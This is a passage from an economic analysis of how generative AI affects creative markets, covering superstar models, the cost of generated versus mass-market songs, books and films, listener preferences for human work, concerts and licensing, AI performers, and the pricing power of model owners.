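Zhang's earlier model points towards both stronger hits and a longer tail. In Zhang (2024), in *The Influence of Generative AI on Content Platforms*, the audience for a work of quality q is

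T(q) = θq^β

where θ sets the overall scale and β measures how strongly audiences favour quality. If β is 3, a work of quality 11 draws 33% more people than one of quality 10, which resembles Rosen's result that a small lead in talent produces a large lead in income. Zhang argues that AI will increase the supply of high-quality work and so concentrate audiences on top creators. He also argues that lower costs will bring more diverse works and so give niche creators an audience.

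The formula alone does not establish the first prediction. The ratio between the two audiences depends only on β and the two qualities, and adding AI works does not change them. If AI improved every creator's work by 10%, their shares would stay the same, and if it helped weaker creators most, audiences would spread out. The formula does not establish the niche prediction either, because it ranks works by quality and leaves out differences in taste. Both predictions may still be right, but they rest more on Zhang's reasoning about platforms and costs than on the mathematics.

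In both models the best human creators survive, and the main difference is what happens to everyone else. The book data fit neither model neatly. Reimers and Waldfogel's readership charts show no hollow, because the number of human books at each level of readership has stayed about the same and AI books have been added in the lower and middle ranges. On the stock-image site, many human artists left, the weakest first, and the remaining sales became more concentrated. This is closer to the hollow-middle model, although the artists left from the lower end of the human market, not the middle.

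The number of moderately popular novels may rise while fewer human novelists earn a moderate income, if AI-heavy books account for the added titles and take much of the revenue. Chakrabarty and colleagues found that revenue per human novel fell, which is consistent with this explanation, though they did not test it. Zhang's earlier model would predict that AI makes established stars richer, but none of the studies has found this.

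The hollow-middle model also holds AI's maximum quality fixed, and its simulations use settings chosen so that some but not all human creators survive. But that maximum has been rising. In 2023, AI books were missing from the most-read group in Reimers and Waldfogel's data, and by 2025 they had begun to appear at higher levels. Human authors whose work is safely better than AI's best today may not stay ahead.

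## When a work made for one person replaces a hit

Each AI novel on Amazon or AI track on Deezer is made for a mass market, so it can spread its cost over many buyers. A work generated for one person can't do this, because the model has to run again for each person, but it only has to please that person. Hits will lose their audience if people value this closer fit to their taste enough to outweigh the extra cost and the loss of songs their friends also know.

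### What a work costs per person

Let F be the fixed cost of a hit and N the number of times people play it. The hit's cost per play is F/N, which falls as N grows. A work generated for one person costs c each time, however many people use the service. The hit is therefore cheaper per play when N is greater than F/c, and generation is cheaper when N is smaller.

A song now costs very little to generate. At the plan prices Sacra lists, Suno's subscribers pay 1.2 to 1.6 cents a song if they use their whole allowance. Suno's computing cost is probably lower, since its chief executive, Mikey Shulman, describes music models as "pretty small" in Sequoia Capital's interview *Suno's Mikey Shulman*. Text is cheaper still. In 2025 OpenAI charged developers $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) written by its GPT-5 model. At that price, a 300-word page of about 400 tokens costs 0.4 cents and a 100,000-word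 novel costs about $1.33, though drafts and rereading could multiply that. Video costs far more. In late 2025, developers paid 10 cents a second, or $6 a minute, for the basic version of Sora 2, OpenAI's video model.

The table compares these prices with the cost of three hits. The $1 million for the song and the $50,000 for the novel are assumptions. The film's audience size is an estimate based on an assumed average ticket price of $9.

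| | The hit | Cost per person, F/N | Cost to generate one, c | Audience at which they are equal, F/c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song | "Ordinary" by Alex Warren: $1 million, 746 million US streams in 2025 | 0.13 cents | 1.6 cents | 62.5 million plays |
| Novel | A bestseller: $50,000, 1 million readers | 5 cents | $1.33 | 38,000 readers |
| Three-hour film | *Avengers: Endgame*: about $350 million, 310 million tickets | $1.13 | $1,080 | 320,000 viewers |

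The hit is cheaper in every row. Even at one-hundredth of its 2025 price, generated video would cost nearly ten times as much per viewer as *Endgame*. A generated song comes closer because its owner can replay it. After 12 plays, a 1.6-cent song has also cost 0.13 cents a play.

Most works, however, are not hits. A song that a band records for $1,000 needs 62,500 plays before it costs less per play than an AI-generated one. Nearly nine in ten of the tracks Luminate counted in 2025 had 1,000 streams or fewer. On cost alone, generation is a much greater threat to rarely played songs than to hits.

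### The listener's choice

Listeners don't see these costs. They compare what each work is worth to them with what they have to give up for it. Someone chooses the generated work when

q + m − p − e > Q + S − P

On the left, q is the quality of the generated work, m its match value, p its price and e the effort of asking for it. On the right, Q is the quality of the hit, S its social value and P its price. If she already subscribes to both Spotify and Suno, neither choice costs her anything more, so p and P drop out until she considers cancelling one of them.

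Suppose a student wants an hour of music to study by, and later wants to hear a famous singer's new hour-long album. The values in the table are invented, but the prices are realistic. An hour of streaming is about 18 songs. At 0.4 cents each, they earn rights holders about 7 cents, or 11 cents including the third that Spotify keeps. Eighteen new Suno songs cost 29 cents, or 6 cents an hour if she plays each one five times.

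| | Studying: generated music | Studying: popular playlist | Evening: generated songs in the singer's style | Evening: the singer's album |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | $0.50 | $0.60 | $3.00 | $5.00 |
| Match value | $0.30 | $0 | $1.50 | $0 |
| Social value | $0 | $0 | $0 | $4.00 |
| Price | −$0.06 | −$0.11 | −$0.29 | −$0.11 |
| Effort | −$0.05 | $0 | −$1.00 | $0 |
| Total | $0.69 | $0.49 | $3.21 | $8.89 |

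The generated study music wins although it is slightly worse, because she can ask for slow piano with no vocals or sudden changes, and one request supplies weeks of it. The album wins easily in the evening. If the model became as good as the singer, the value of the generated songs would rise only to $5.21, and they would win only if the album's social value fell below about 32 cents.

Better models therefore do more damage to hits that people enjoy only for their sound than to hits that people enjoy together. This follows from Adler's account of stardom but not from Rosen's.

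The effort term can also be positive, because some people enjoy making songs. Shulman says that on any given day 90% of Suno's users make something, mostly for the pleasure of making it rather than to use the song elsewhere. He compares this to cooking, which people enjoy even when a restaurant would serve them a better meal. If the student enjoys writing prompts enough that the hour of effort is worth $1 to her instead of costing $1, the generated songs gain $2, as much as they gained from matching the singer's quality. With both changes they reach $7.21, still less than the album.

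### Uses that meet the condition first

Generated works should replace human-made ones first where people gain nothing from knowing that others have the same work. Background music is the clearest case, and Spotify's cheap piano tracks had already replaced musicians there whom listeners could not name. Suno's 500 songs a month, at a little over three minutes each, last about 27 hours, so a person who studies for 100 hours a month has to replay them or pay for a larger plan. Repeats probably matter little when nobody is listening closely.

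The social value of a stock image can be negative, since a photograph that appears on three rival websites makes all three look unoriginal. A picture made for one article is new, and a journalist who can describe the picture she needs has little reason to search through thousands of others. She has more reason to search if the picture must show a real event, a real product or a particular person.

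Advertising differs because the advertiser, rather than the viewer, requests and pays for the work. The advertiser can spread the effort of one request over thousands of versions, each for a different group of customers. Match value is nearly all that matters in a plumber's local advertisement, but a perfume company that hires a film star is buying social value, because its customers partly want a brand that other people recognise.

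Erotica and role-play combine high match value with privacy. A reader may prefer that nobody knows what she reads, and a character that answers her cannot be the same for anyone else. Yet role-play still uses characters from hits. PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026) describes how Character.AI, one of the best-known role-play services, lets people talk to AI versions of characters they already love. In 2025, Disney demanded that Character.AI stop using Disney characters. Someone who talks to a superhero from a film gets a private conversation, but its appeal depends partly on the film's fame.

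It is unclear whether stories made for one child will replace popular children's books. A four-year-old may be delighted by a story about herself and her own dog, and her parents need only a few sentences to ask for it. Shulman says he made two songs with his five-year-old in one day, and that almost nobody else would want to hear them. But children also ask for the characters on their friends' lunchboxes, and they ask for the same book many times, which makes a printed book very cheap per reading. Generated stories are more likely to replace a forgettable picture book than a series the whole class knows.

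### What people do with generated works so far

The best evidence on music comes from Suno, and it suggests that people use the service much more to make songs than to listen to them. In November 2025 its users made 7 million songs and streamed 20 million minutes of music a day, according to AI Musicpreneur, a small trade blog. Suno's songs average three to three and a half minutes, so that is roughly 6 million plays a day, or about one for each song made. Luminate counted 14 billion audio streams a day worldwide in 2025, about 2,300 for every play on Suno.

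These figures leave out songs that people downloaded or posted elsewhere, and Suno has grown since. Menlo Ventures' *Doubling Down on Suno, the Platform for Creative Entertainment* (2026) puts the average session at 55 minutes, against about 30 for Spotify. Menlo has invested in Suno, and a session includes time spent writing prompts and choosing between versions. Gizmodo reports that users, mostly young men, spent more than 20 minutes a day producing music. Time on Suno may replace time spent on video games as easily as time spent listening to hits. Shulman says that the music industry has a lot to learn from gaming.

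A few people have switched almost completely to AI-generated music. O'Brien's article for The Verge, *Nobody wants to tell me why*, describes posts by such listeners on Suno's Reddit forum. One person had played their own AI music 2,239 times in a year, about six songs a day. Others had nearly stopped using Spotify, and one wrote that the generated music suited their taste better than most music by real bands. O'Brien contacted well over a dozen of these people and none would talk to him, so nobody knows how typical they are, and a forum for enthusiasts is where such listeners would gather. By contrast, AI Musicpreneur cites a Billboard report that most users leave Suno after a month, and Lazarus reported in July 2026 that only 2 million of the 100 million people who have ever used it were paying subscribers.

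Some people also use Suno to reach an audience. Menlo describes a spring 2026 trend in which TikTok and Instagram users turned text messages into songs. It also describes a Suno song about Puerto Rico that people were calling the song of the summer. A song made from one couple's messages has high match value for the couple, but it becomes an ordinary hit if a million strangers laugh at it.

Companion chatbots show stronger demand for works made for one person. AI companion apps earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS, more than 12 times as much as in the same quarter of 2023. That is about 5% of what Spotify pays to rights holders in a quarter. Figures for time spent are less useful. Sensor Tower (2026), a market research firm, projected that time spent on generative AI apps would more than double in a year, but this includes time spent using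 ChatGPT for work or homework.

Character.AI's finances suggest that such conversations are hard to sell when every reply needs new computing. In October 2026 the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets an American company keep operating while it deals with its creditors. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) repeats figures that 404 Media published from the chief executive's court declaration.

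| Average per month | Spending on computing |
|---|---|
| 2024 | $13.8 million |
| 2025 | $10 million |
| January to August 2026 | $7 million |

Character.ai's monthly revenue, including advertising, peaked at $5.3 million, and subscriptions never brought in more than $2.8 million a month. The company halved its computing bill, partly by switching to open-weight models, but even its best month's revenue would not have covered the smaller bill, let alone salaries. Matters were made worse by lawsuits, including one by the family of a user who killed himself after talking to one of its chatbots. But according to Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, the company told the court that its business was unsustainable even without the legal problems.

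A flat subscription is a poor fit for a product whose cost rises with use. If a user pays $10 a month and each hour of conversation costs the company 20 cents, the company earns $8 from someone who talks for ten hours and loses $10 on someone who talks for a hundred. It therefore loses the most money on the users with the highest match value. Spotify doesn't have this problem, because heavy listening doesn't raise its total royalties. Character.AI's failure is evidence about one company's costs and revenue, not about demand for these conversations. The computing needed for each reply has also been getting cheaper.

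Video meets the same difficulty sooner. In September 2025, OpenAI launched an app for Sora 2 where people made short clips and scrolled through other people's. The app reached the top of Apple's app store, but its downloads then fell, according to *上线只活了180天，AI应用层的泡沫被戳破了*, an article by the Chinese outlet Tencent Tech about AI apps that closed within months. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling* that OpenAI announced the closure in March 2026 because Sora used too much computing. OpenAI's *Sora 2 is here* (2025) now carries a notice that the product has been unavailable since 26 April.

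At the developer price, a person who made ten 10-second clips a day would have used $10 worth of video daily, while a TikTok clip is free to watch. Sora is an imperfect test of individually generated works because much of its appeal lay in a feed of clips by strangers. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* notes that xAI and Google continued with their own video models when OpenAI closed Sora.

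### Seufert's argument that sales will spread out

Eric Seufert, who writes about digital advertising, expects personalisation to spread sales over many more products. In *The Prosperous Society, Part 3*, a spring 2026 episode of the Mobile Dev Memo podcast, he criticises the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that about a fifth of causes produce four-fifths of results. He thinks people mistook it for a law of nature. In the mid-20th century, a factory had to make huge numbers of the same washing machine to cover its costs and could advertise only through a few channels that reached everyone, so companies made things for the average customer.

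The internet let stores stock unlimited niche products, but Seufert argues these stayed hard to discover, because an app store can put only a few apps at the top of a page. He expects AI to remove that limit. Suppose 10,000 of 300 million Americans would love a certain album, and showing someone an advertisement costs one cent. Advertising to everybody costs $300 for each person who would love it. If software can choose an audience in which one person in 100 would, the cost falls to $1. Niche products then become profitable, more producers make them, and people's choices among them give the software more data about taste. He expects the smallest profitable market to shrink, perhaps to a single person.

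In the inequality, Seufert's mechanisms raise m and lower e, since software that already has information about a person's tastes can offer them what they like without being asked. Cheap generation also lowers p. None of these changes affects S. His case is therefore strong for background music, stock images and much of ordinary shopping, where people don't mind having different things from their neighbours, and weakest for a famous singer's album. He argues that people buy things partly to express who they are, which would raise match value, but a band T-shirt expresses something only to people who have heard of the band.

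Seufert's conclusion is narrower than the episode's subtitle, *The Collapse of the Pareto Principle*. He says that talent, reputation, network effects and limited attention will keep producing concentration, and that some distributions will flatten while others stay the same. This prediction is hard to disprove and resembles the one Anderson made for the internet in 2004. Download data from the following years showed growth at both ends of the market.

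Personalised works could make the remaining market more concentrated. Suppose people listen to 100 hours of music, 60 of hits and 40 of background tracks by little-known musicians, and generated music then replaces 30 of the background hours. Hits still have 60 hours, but their share of the hours spent on human performers rises from 60% to 86%. The stars earn no more, and the little-known musicians have lost three-quarters of their audience.

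The 30 hours have also moved from many sellers to however few companies run the generators. Replying to a listener in April 2026, Seufert said he expected concentration to increase in a similar way among the companies that connect products with buyers, at least in the short term, because the tools are expensive to build. In the long term he expects it to flatten, as advertisers learn to measure results on more channels and niche products begin to carry advertisements themselves.

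## Why audiences may keep paying for human stars

In the student example, the famous singer's album beats the generated songs mostly because of the assumed $4 of social value. Real listeners may value sharing a song with other people more or less than that, and they may also care whether a person made it. Stars are also protected because much of what they sell is not a recording.

### Works that other people know

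The technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *Content and Community* that shared works create communities. Setting type for a book was expensive, so early printers chose the most widely used dialect of a language to sell more copies. Readers adopted that dialect, and the common culture around books and newspapers helped to create nation-states. A chatbot gives each person a different answer, which Thompson calls "useless for creating common ground". He expects people who spend more time with individualised media to want shared works more. He gives the example of sport, which he doesn't play but can talk about with the people around him.

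Thompson's argument extends Adler's account of why fans gather around the same artist, and there is some evidence for it. Luminate classes 20% of US music listeners as superfans, meaning they engage with artists in at least five ways, such as buying merchandise. Talking about artists with friends and family ranks second among superfans' activities, behind going to concerts. Thompson has an interest in the outcome because he sells subscriptions to a publication and hopes a community will form around it. He concedes that his optimism may be wishful thinking.

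Social value protects hits, however, whether or not the performer is human. Friends can talk about an AI-made song as easily as any other. A woman who discusses music with ten friends gains little from a star's millions of other fans, and one of the ten could generate an album for the group. Fame still helps when she meets a new colleague or a cousin's husband, because she and the other person are both likely to know a hit. Generated music is therefore probably a greater threat to bands popular within one circle of friends than to stars known in every circle.

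### Whether it matters that a person made it

Thompson goes further in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, arguing that "humans want humans". He expects good AI art to raise the value of human art because people will care where a work came from. Chess offers some support. The best chess engine would beat Magnus Carlsen, the top-ranked player, 100 times out of 100, yet almost nobody watches engines play each other, as Rubenfeld points out in *Will AI Disrupt Taylor Swift?*. Meanwhile, the audience for human chess has grown enormously. But chess is a contest between people, and someone listening to a song on a run may care less about who made it.

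Researchers can test this by playing everyone the same music and changing only what they say about its origin. He and Sun (2026), in *Human–AI emotional resonance in generative music*, reviewed 18 studies of listeners, including these four:

| Music | Participants | Effect of attributing it to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Classical piano, supposedly played by a pianist or by an AI piano | 120 | Lower ratings for liking, quality, engagement and emotion |
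| Electronic and classical excerpts, all composed by people | 1,359 in five experiments | Lower ratings for classical or human-sounding music, but little or no effect for some electronic music |
| The same material, described as human or AI in origin | 422 in two experiments | Less appreciation and emotional intensity, especially among people who think only humans are creative |
| Eight AI-generated pop songs | 64 | No general penalty, and higher ratings for positive emotion |

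The penalty is clearest for classical music and weakest for electronic music and pop, though the pop study was small and used songs from a single generator. Another study in the review found that people's stated resistance to AI music weakened after they heard it, although some remained reluctant to support it.

Part of the penalty for AI labels may instead be a bonus for human work. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), listeners who believed they were hearing soundtracks gave the music an average liking rating of 3.15, compared with 2.87 for those who believed it was AI-generated and 2.89 for those with no information. The AI label therefore made almost no difference compared with giving no information. The word "soundtrack" may have raised ratings by suggesting a film as well as a human composer. If the result holds more widely, human musicians gain by proving that they made their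 work, while AI tracks lose little when their origin isn't disclosed.

Liking a piece can also affect who people think made it. In *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025), 32 of the 34 people who preferred the AI version of a calm piece thought a person had composed it. Perhaps they would have rejected it had they known, or perhaps people assume that anything they like was made by a human. In the same experiment, people judged the music about equally effective whether it was labelled correctly, labelled falsely or not labelled at all.

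The best evidence against a preference for human work comes from an experiment with real money. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing* (2025), Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story, telling some that a person had written it and others that an AI had. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower. But the two groups said they would pay about as much, or do about as much work, to finish it, and they spent about as long reading. This was true even of the 36% who said that they valued human writing more. Any payment came out of what participants earned from the study, according to Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025).

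The experiment provides little evidence of how a fan would react to learning that her favourite novelist used AI. A reader halfway through a story wants to know the ending, whoever wrote it, and nobody in the study had followed the author for years.

Surveys show the same gap between attitudes and behaviour. Deezer and the polling company Ipsos questioned 9,000 people in eight countries in both 2025 and 2026. In the first survey, 97% could not identify the AI songs in a blind test, and 45% of streaming users wanted to filter out fully AI-generated music. In the second, 41% wanted a filter and 72% wanted to know when a service recommended such music (Deezer, 2026). About 74% thought their own playlists contained none, but when Deezer checked the libraries of more than 53,000 people who joined from other services in October 2026, 57% had at least one fully AI-generated track.

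If those newcomers resemble the people in the survey, at least 31% of users have an AI track without knowing it, since 74% believed their playlists had none. However, one track in a library of hundreds makes up little of a user's listening, and Deezer has a commercial interest in public concern about AI music. The figures still suggest that a preference for human music has little effect unless services label AI tracks.

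"Rubberz" came out in 2026 under the name of the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin and reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main US singles chart. According to the music news site Stereogum (2026), some listeners suspected AI before the song came out, and the rapper and his producer denied it. Then Treblo, a company that makes a music generator, released a detector that rated the song as very likely made by its model. The suspicion didn't stop the song from becoming a hit, but the denials suggest that the rapper expected an admission to hurt him. His name and existing fans may also have helped the song in a way that an unknown uploader could not copy.

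### Concerts, merchandise and access

Rubenfeld notes that a club playing David Guetta's records all night may charge little at the door, but people pay hundreds of dollars when Guetta plays them himself. The sound is nearly the same, so most of the extra money is for his presence.

Economists call such products complements, because people want them more when they also have the original product. Shapiro's *What If All Media is Marketing?* describes a pattern in markets as different as food and stock trading. When a market becomes easy to enter, supply grows rapidly, buyers become more sensitive to price, and prices fall towards marginal cost. Profit then moves to whatever complements remain scarce. If AI has this effect on songs and films, Shapiro argues, they will become advertisements for concerts, merchandise and fan clubs. He thinks this change has already begun, since recorded music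 promotes tours and some of the biggest YouTubers earn more from snacks, courses and live events than from their videos.

Concerts already bring in far more per customer than streaming. Taylor Swift's Eras tour, which ended in December 2024, sold about $2.08 billion of tickets to 10.2 million people, or $204 each. At 0.4 cents a stream, a fan would have to play Swift's songs 51,000 times to bring in as much, although a tour costs far more to put on. NPR's *Is 2026 the fakest year in music?* (2026) reports that young adults are spending more than ever on concert tickets, and that Harry Styles's 30 nights at Madison Square Garden in New York sold out almost immediately. Ticketmaster then cancelled thousands of those tickets because scalpers had bought them with fake accounts. Scalpers expect fans to pay more than the official price, so Styles could probably have charged more.

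Concert income is also very concentrated. The economist Alan Krueger calculated that the top 1% of performers took 60% of concert revenue in 2017, up from 26% in 1982. A move from recordings to concerts would therefore preserve the superstar market, even though concerts, unlike recordings, can reach only a limited audience.

The weak point in Shapiro's argument is that recordings can advertise a concert only if people listen to them. If a singer has a million listeners who each play her songs 100 times a year, her recordings generate $400,000 at 0.4 cents a stream. If 2% of those listeners buy a $100 ticket, her concerts take in $2 million.

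| | Recordings | Tickets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $400,000 | $2,000,000 | $2,400,000 |
| Recordings become free, and she keeps her audience | $0 | $2,000,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Recordings keep their price, and 30% of her audience moves to generated music | $280,000 | $1,400,000 | $1,680,000 |

The star loses more money if 30% of her audience leaves than if the price of her recordings falls to zero. Shapiro recognises that people's time is limited. American adults already spend about 13 hours a day with media, counting overlapping activities, and the total has stopped growing.

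Shapiro proposes selling more to the most devoted fans, and he offers HYBE, the South Korean company that manages BTS, as a model. *Fan Surplus, HYBE, and the Science of Fandom* reports that recorded music supplied only 45% of HYBE's revenue in 2023. Concerts brought in 16%, merchandise and licensing 15%, video 13%, advertising, appearances and management 7%, and fan clubs 4%. Shapiro counts everything except recordings as income from fandom, but AI can make video too. Concerts, merchandise, licensing and fan clubs look safer, and together they supplied 35%. HYBE's fans are also unusually devoted. Luminate classes 34% of K-pop listeners in the United States as superfans, against 26% of pop listeners and 22% of country listeners.

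Complements such as concert tickets and merchandise protect people who already have fans. A pianist who records for sleep playlists has no fans to buy merchandise, and most novelists cannot draw large live audiences. Even for stars, some of the money may go to whoever controls the venues and tickets. Dozens of US states sued Ticketmaster and its parent company, Live Nation, alleging that they have too much power over live music.

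### Stars who license their voices and faces

Live performers worried about film and radio, but both made the most famous of them bigger stars. The Economist's *The dawn of the omnistar* (2023) predicted that AI would do the same, by letting stars appear "in all markets, in all formats, at all times". Dubbing software would let actors speak foreign languages in their own voices, editing would let busy stars share scenes without meeting, and digital copies would let them perform after death. In Rosen's model, each of these uses lowers the cost of serving a larger audience.

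The Economist supported the prediction with Spotify's figures. In six years, the number of musicians earning over $1,000 a year on the service had more than doubled, while the number earning over $10 million had quintupled. Like the 2025 figures, these counts do not establish that stars pulled ahead. The Economist's film figures are better evidence. The number of films released each year had doubled in two decades, yet the biggest blockbusters had doubled their share of box-office revenue.

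Later deals support part of the prediction. In 2025 the actor Matthew McConaughey used ElevenLabs, a speech company he had invested in, to offer a Spanish audio version of his newsletter in his own voice. Michael Caine licensed his voice to the same company for use in other people's projects. The Economist had mentioned Disney's rights to the voice of James Earl Jones, who played Darth Vader. In 2025, the year after Jones died, players of the video game Fortnite could talk to Vader in an AI version of that voice, with his family's consent.

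Celebrity chatbots have a weaker record. In 2024 Meta withdrew its versions, which The Economist had cited as a taste of the future, less than a year after launching them. It then licensed the voices of Judi Dench and other actors for its general assistant, which people mostly use for reasons other than the voices. Disney's December 2025 agreement with OpenAI covered more than 200 characters for use in Sora but left out actors' faces and voices, and OpenAI closed Sora a few months later. The companies have disclosed few prices, so it is unclear how much stars earn from such deals.

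Constant availability could also reduce what a star can charge. If profit moves to scarce things, as Shapiro argues, a singer gains little from a digital double that will talk to anyone at any hour. ABBA's avatars stay scarce because the group controls where they appear. In 2023 they filled one London arena seven times a week, and fans had to travel there. In *Hollywood was built on movie stardom. AI is changing the rules*, Rottenberg of the Los Angeles Times uses the comedian Kevin Hart, who appears in films, arenas and advertisements, to argue that being everywhere no longer guarantees a star's security.

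Fans may also limit how much stars can use AI. In Deezer's 2026 survey, 45% of people found it acceptable for their favourite artist to use AI to produce, mix or master a track, but 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to use AI to create a whole track with little human involvement. Stars probably risk little by using AI for translation and editing, but more by letting it write their songs.

### Performers invented with AI

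Telisha "Nikki" Jones, a poet from Mississippi, used Suno to create the best-known AI performer, an R&B singer called Xania Monet. Jones writes the lyrics, and Suno generates the voice and music. Monet was the first known AI artist to appear on a Billboard radio chart, and Hallwood Media signed a deal reportedly worth about $3 million. In November 2026 Monet won best artist, song and album at the first AI Music Awards in the United States, where the voters were AI artists (Richwine and Ross, 2026, *New awards show celebrates AI music and its creators*).

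Xania Monet has a modest audience. RouteNote (2026) reported about 432,000 monthly listeners on Spotify in September and about 95 million total streams there. At 0.3 to 0.5 cents each, those streams would have generated $285,000 to $475,000, at most a sixth of the reported deal. Barrett Media's *Xania Monet the First AI Artist Just Cracked Radio* (2025) gives an earlier, lower figure of just over $52,000 in royalties for 44.4 million streams. That works out to only about 0.12 cents a stream, so the royalties and streams may cover different periods or services.

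Other AI performers have done less well than the headlines suggest. Breaking Rust topped Billboard's chart for country song downloads in November 2025 with 2,500 sales in a week. Morgan Wallen led the chart a year earlier with 5,200, and Luke Combs led it in 2020 with 11,100. Luminate found that Monet was the only prominent AI artist in the top 3% of artists in the United States. Kapwing, which makes AI editing software, estimated that the ten biggest AI artists had together made $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube, according to Paste Magazine's *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million on Spotify* (2026). Each of Spotify's top 80 artists generated more than that in 2025 alone.

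Still, a star does not have to be a real person. Marginal Revolution's *What Price Fame?* (2018) describes computer-generated celebrities, first in Japan, who sold out concerts and appeared in commercials years before anyone could generate a song from a typed request. The second most-streamed song in the world in 2025, with 2.43 billion audio streams, was "Golden" by HUNTR/X, a fictional group from the hit Netflix film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Three human singers perform the song, and the film gave the characters a story. Invented singers without such a story may struggle. Rubenfeld notes that Noonoouri, a digital character with 400,000 Instagram followers and a Warner contract, had almost no listeners.

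Monet also has a story, which is Jones's own. Monet's most successful song, "How Was I Supposed to Know?", draws on the death of Jones's father when Jones was eight. At the awards, a presenter told the audience that "the human behind it is real". Because Monet's supporters appeal to the human behind her, her success is weak evidence that listeners don't care about human origin.

Invented performers clearly change who gets paid, but their effect on what listeners want is less clear. A branding executive quoted by Marginal Revolution said that computer-generated stars "are much easier to control" than living ones, and their owners don't have to share royalties with them. In Monet's case, the reported advance went to Jones. Suno, which owns the model, may earn little more than a subscription fee from Monet, its most famous singer, because its paid plans include commercial rights.

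## Whether model owners can keep prices above cost

Suno or any other model owner has to charge well above the cost of running its model to earn more than a subscription fee from works like Xania Monet's songs. Whether it can depends on how much better its model is than the next-best one and how easily customers can switch.

### One training run, hundreds of millions of users

A trained model resembles one of Rosen's star performers, because its owner pays for training once and can then serve anyone. *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) mentions speculation that training OpenAI's GPT-5 cost about $1 billion. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users in February 2026, which would put the training cost at about $1.11 per user. A rival with nine million users would have to recover about $111 from each to pay for an equally expensive model.

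Unlike a recording, a model needs new computation for every answer. Goldstein and Salib put the cost of serving ChatGPT's users at perhaps $5 billion, five times the supposed cost of training. In Rosen's account, stars also keep their incomes only if lesser performers are poor substitutes, but several companies sell models that do much the same work.

### Korinek and Ng's markup

Korinek and Ng (2017), in *The Macroeconomics of Superstars*, worked out what the owner of such a technology can charge. In their model, many small firms make a product in the traditional way, with workers and equipment, and competition holds the price at their cost per unit, u. One company then invents software that does a fraction γ of the tasks, and nobody else can copy it. The company pays a fixed cost for the software, but repeating the software's share of the work costs nothing, so each unit now costs the company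 only (1 − γ)u. It sets the price

P = μ(1 − γ)u, where μ = min{1/(1 − γ), ε/(ε − 1)}

Here μ is the markup over the company's own cost, and ε measures how strongly sales respond to price. The company's markup is the smaller of two values. A markup of 1/(1 − γ) brings the price to u, and at any higher price customers would go back to the traditional firms. A markup of ε/(ε − 1) is the most profitable one for a company with no rivals.

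Suppose composers sell 100 advertising jingles a week at $100 each and ε is 2, so sales quadruple when the price halves.

| Share of the work automated, γ | Cost per jingle | Markup, μ | Price | Jingles sold | Paid to people and equipment | Company's profit before its fixed cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | $100 | 1 | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 20% | $80 | 1.25 | $100 | 100 | $8,000 | $2,000 |
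| 50% | $50 | 2 | $100 | 100 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| 80% | $20 | 2 | $40 | 625 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| 90% | $10 | 2 | $20 | 2,500 | $25,000 | $25,000 |

Until half of the work is automated, the price advertisers pay stays the same, and the company gains exactly what composers and their suppliers lose. After that point the company earns more by cutting its price, and sales grow enough for spending on people and equipment to recover. The company's share of revenue is the smaller of γ and 1/ε, so here it never exceeds half.

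The model's prediction that people's pay recovers depends on customers wanting 25 times as many jingles, and it no longer holds if sales barely respond to price. Advertisers might want that many if they can make a different jingle for each town, but listeners who already have more songs than they can play probably won't want 25 times as many.

Korinek and Ng then add a second company with the same software. If each company decides how much to sell while taking the other's sales as given, the markup falls to 2ε/(2ε − 1). In the last row of the table, the price drops from $20 to $13.33, and the companies' profit drops from half of revenue to a quarter. Extended to four companies, the same formula gives a price of $11.43 and a profit of one-eighth of revenue. If companies instead sell identical products and win customers by undercutting one another, which economists call Bertrand competition,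 two companies are enough to push the price down to the $10 cost.

Korinek and Ng also suggest that governments could pay for such software and give it to every firm, which would eliminate the superstar profits. Developers of open-weight models do something similar by letting anyone download their models.

### The limit set by the next-best model

The two companies in that example sell the same thing, but real models differ in quality. A leader can therefore charge more than its rival, up to the value of the difference:

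p ≤ c + (v₁ − v₂)

Here v₁ is what the leader's work is worth to a user, v₂ is what the next-best model's work is worth, and c is the next-best model's marginal cost, the lowest price at which its owner would supply it. Under the same limit, artist B could charge no more than the value of her lead over artist A.

Suppose a father wants a birthday song for his daughter, and a film studio wants a 30-second crowd scene in which every face stays the same from shot to shot. Filming the scene would cost $20,000. The best model produces a usable version, but the next-best model's version needs $15,000 of repairs by visual-effects artists. These figures are invented.

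| | Birthday song | Crowd scene | Crowd scene after the rival improves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the best model's work, v₁ | $5.00 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Value of the next-best model's work, v₂ | $4.90 | $5,000 | $19,000 |
| Next-best model's marginal cost, c | $0.02 | $50 | $50 |
| Highest price the leader can charge | $0.12 | $15,050 | $1,050 |
| What the user keeps | $4.88 | $4,950 | $18,950 |

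The father loves the song, but he would love the other model's song almost as much, so he keeps nearly all the value. Many of the works people generate for themselves, such as study music and bedtime stories, are probably closer to the birthday song than to the crowd scene. Model owners could sell billions of these works and earn little on each.

The studio pays a high price for the leading model only while the rival model fails at the task. Once the rival's version needs only $1,000 of repairs, the most the leader can charge falls by 93%, even though its own model is as good as before.

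To charge $15,050, the owner must also be able to tell its customers apart. If it sells both kinds of work at one price per second, it must either lose the father's business or undercharge the studio. Some AI companies hope to charge for results instead, such as a fee for each customer complaint their software resolves. Narayanan and Kapur doubt in *Up the Stack* that this will work soon, because the companies cannot yet measure what their customers gain.

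### Price competition in 2024

OpenAI looked like a monopolist in September 2023, when its GPT-4 was clearly the best language model and the company had most of the market. Fourteen months later, Korinek and Vipra's *Concentrating Intelligence* (2024) reported that 16 AI developers had models that surpassed the original GPT-4.

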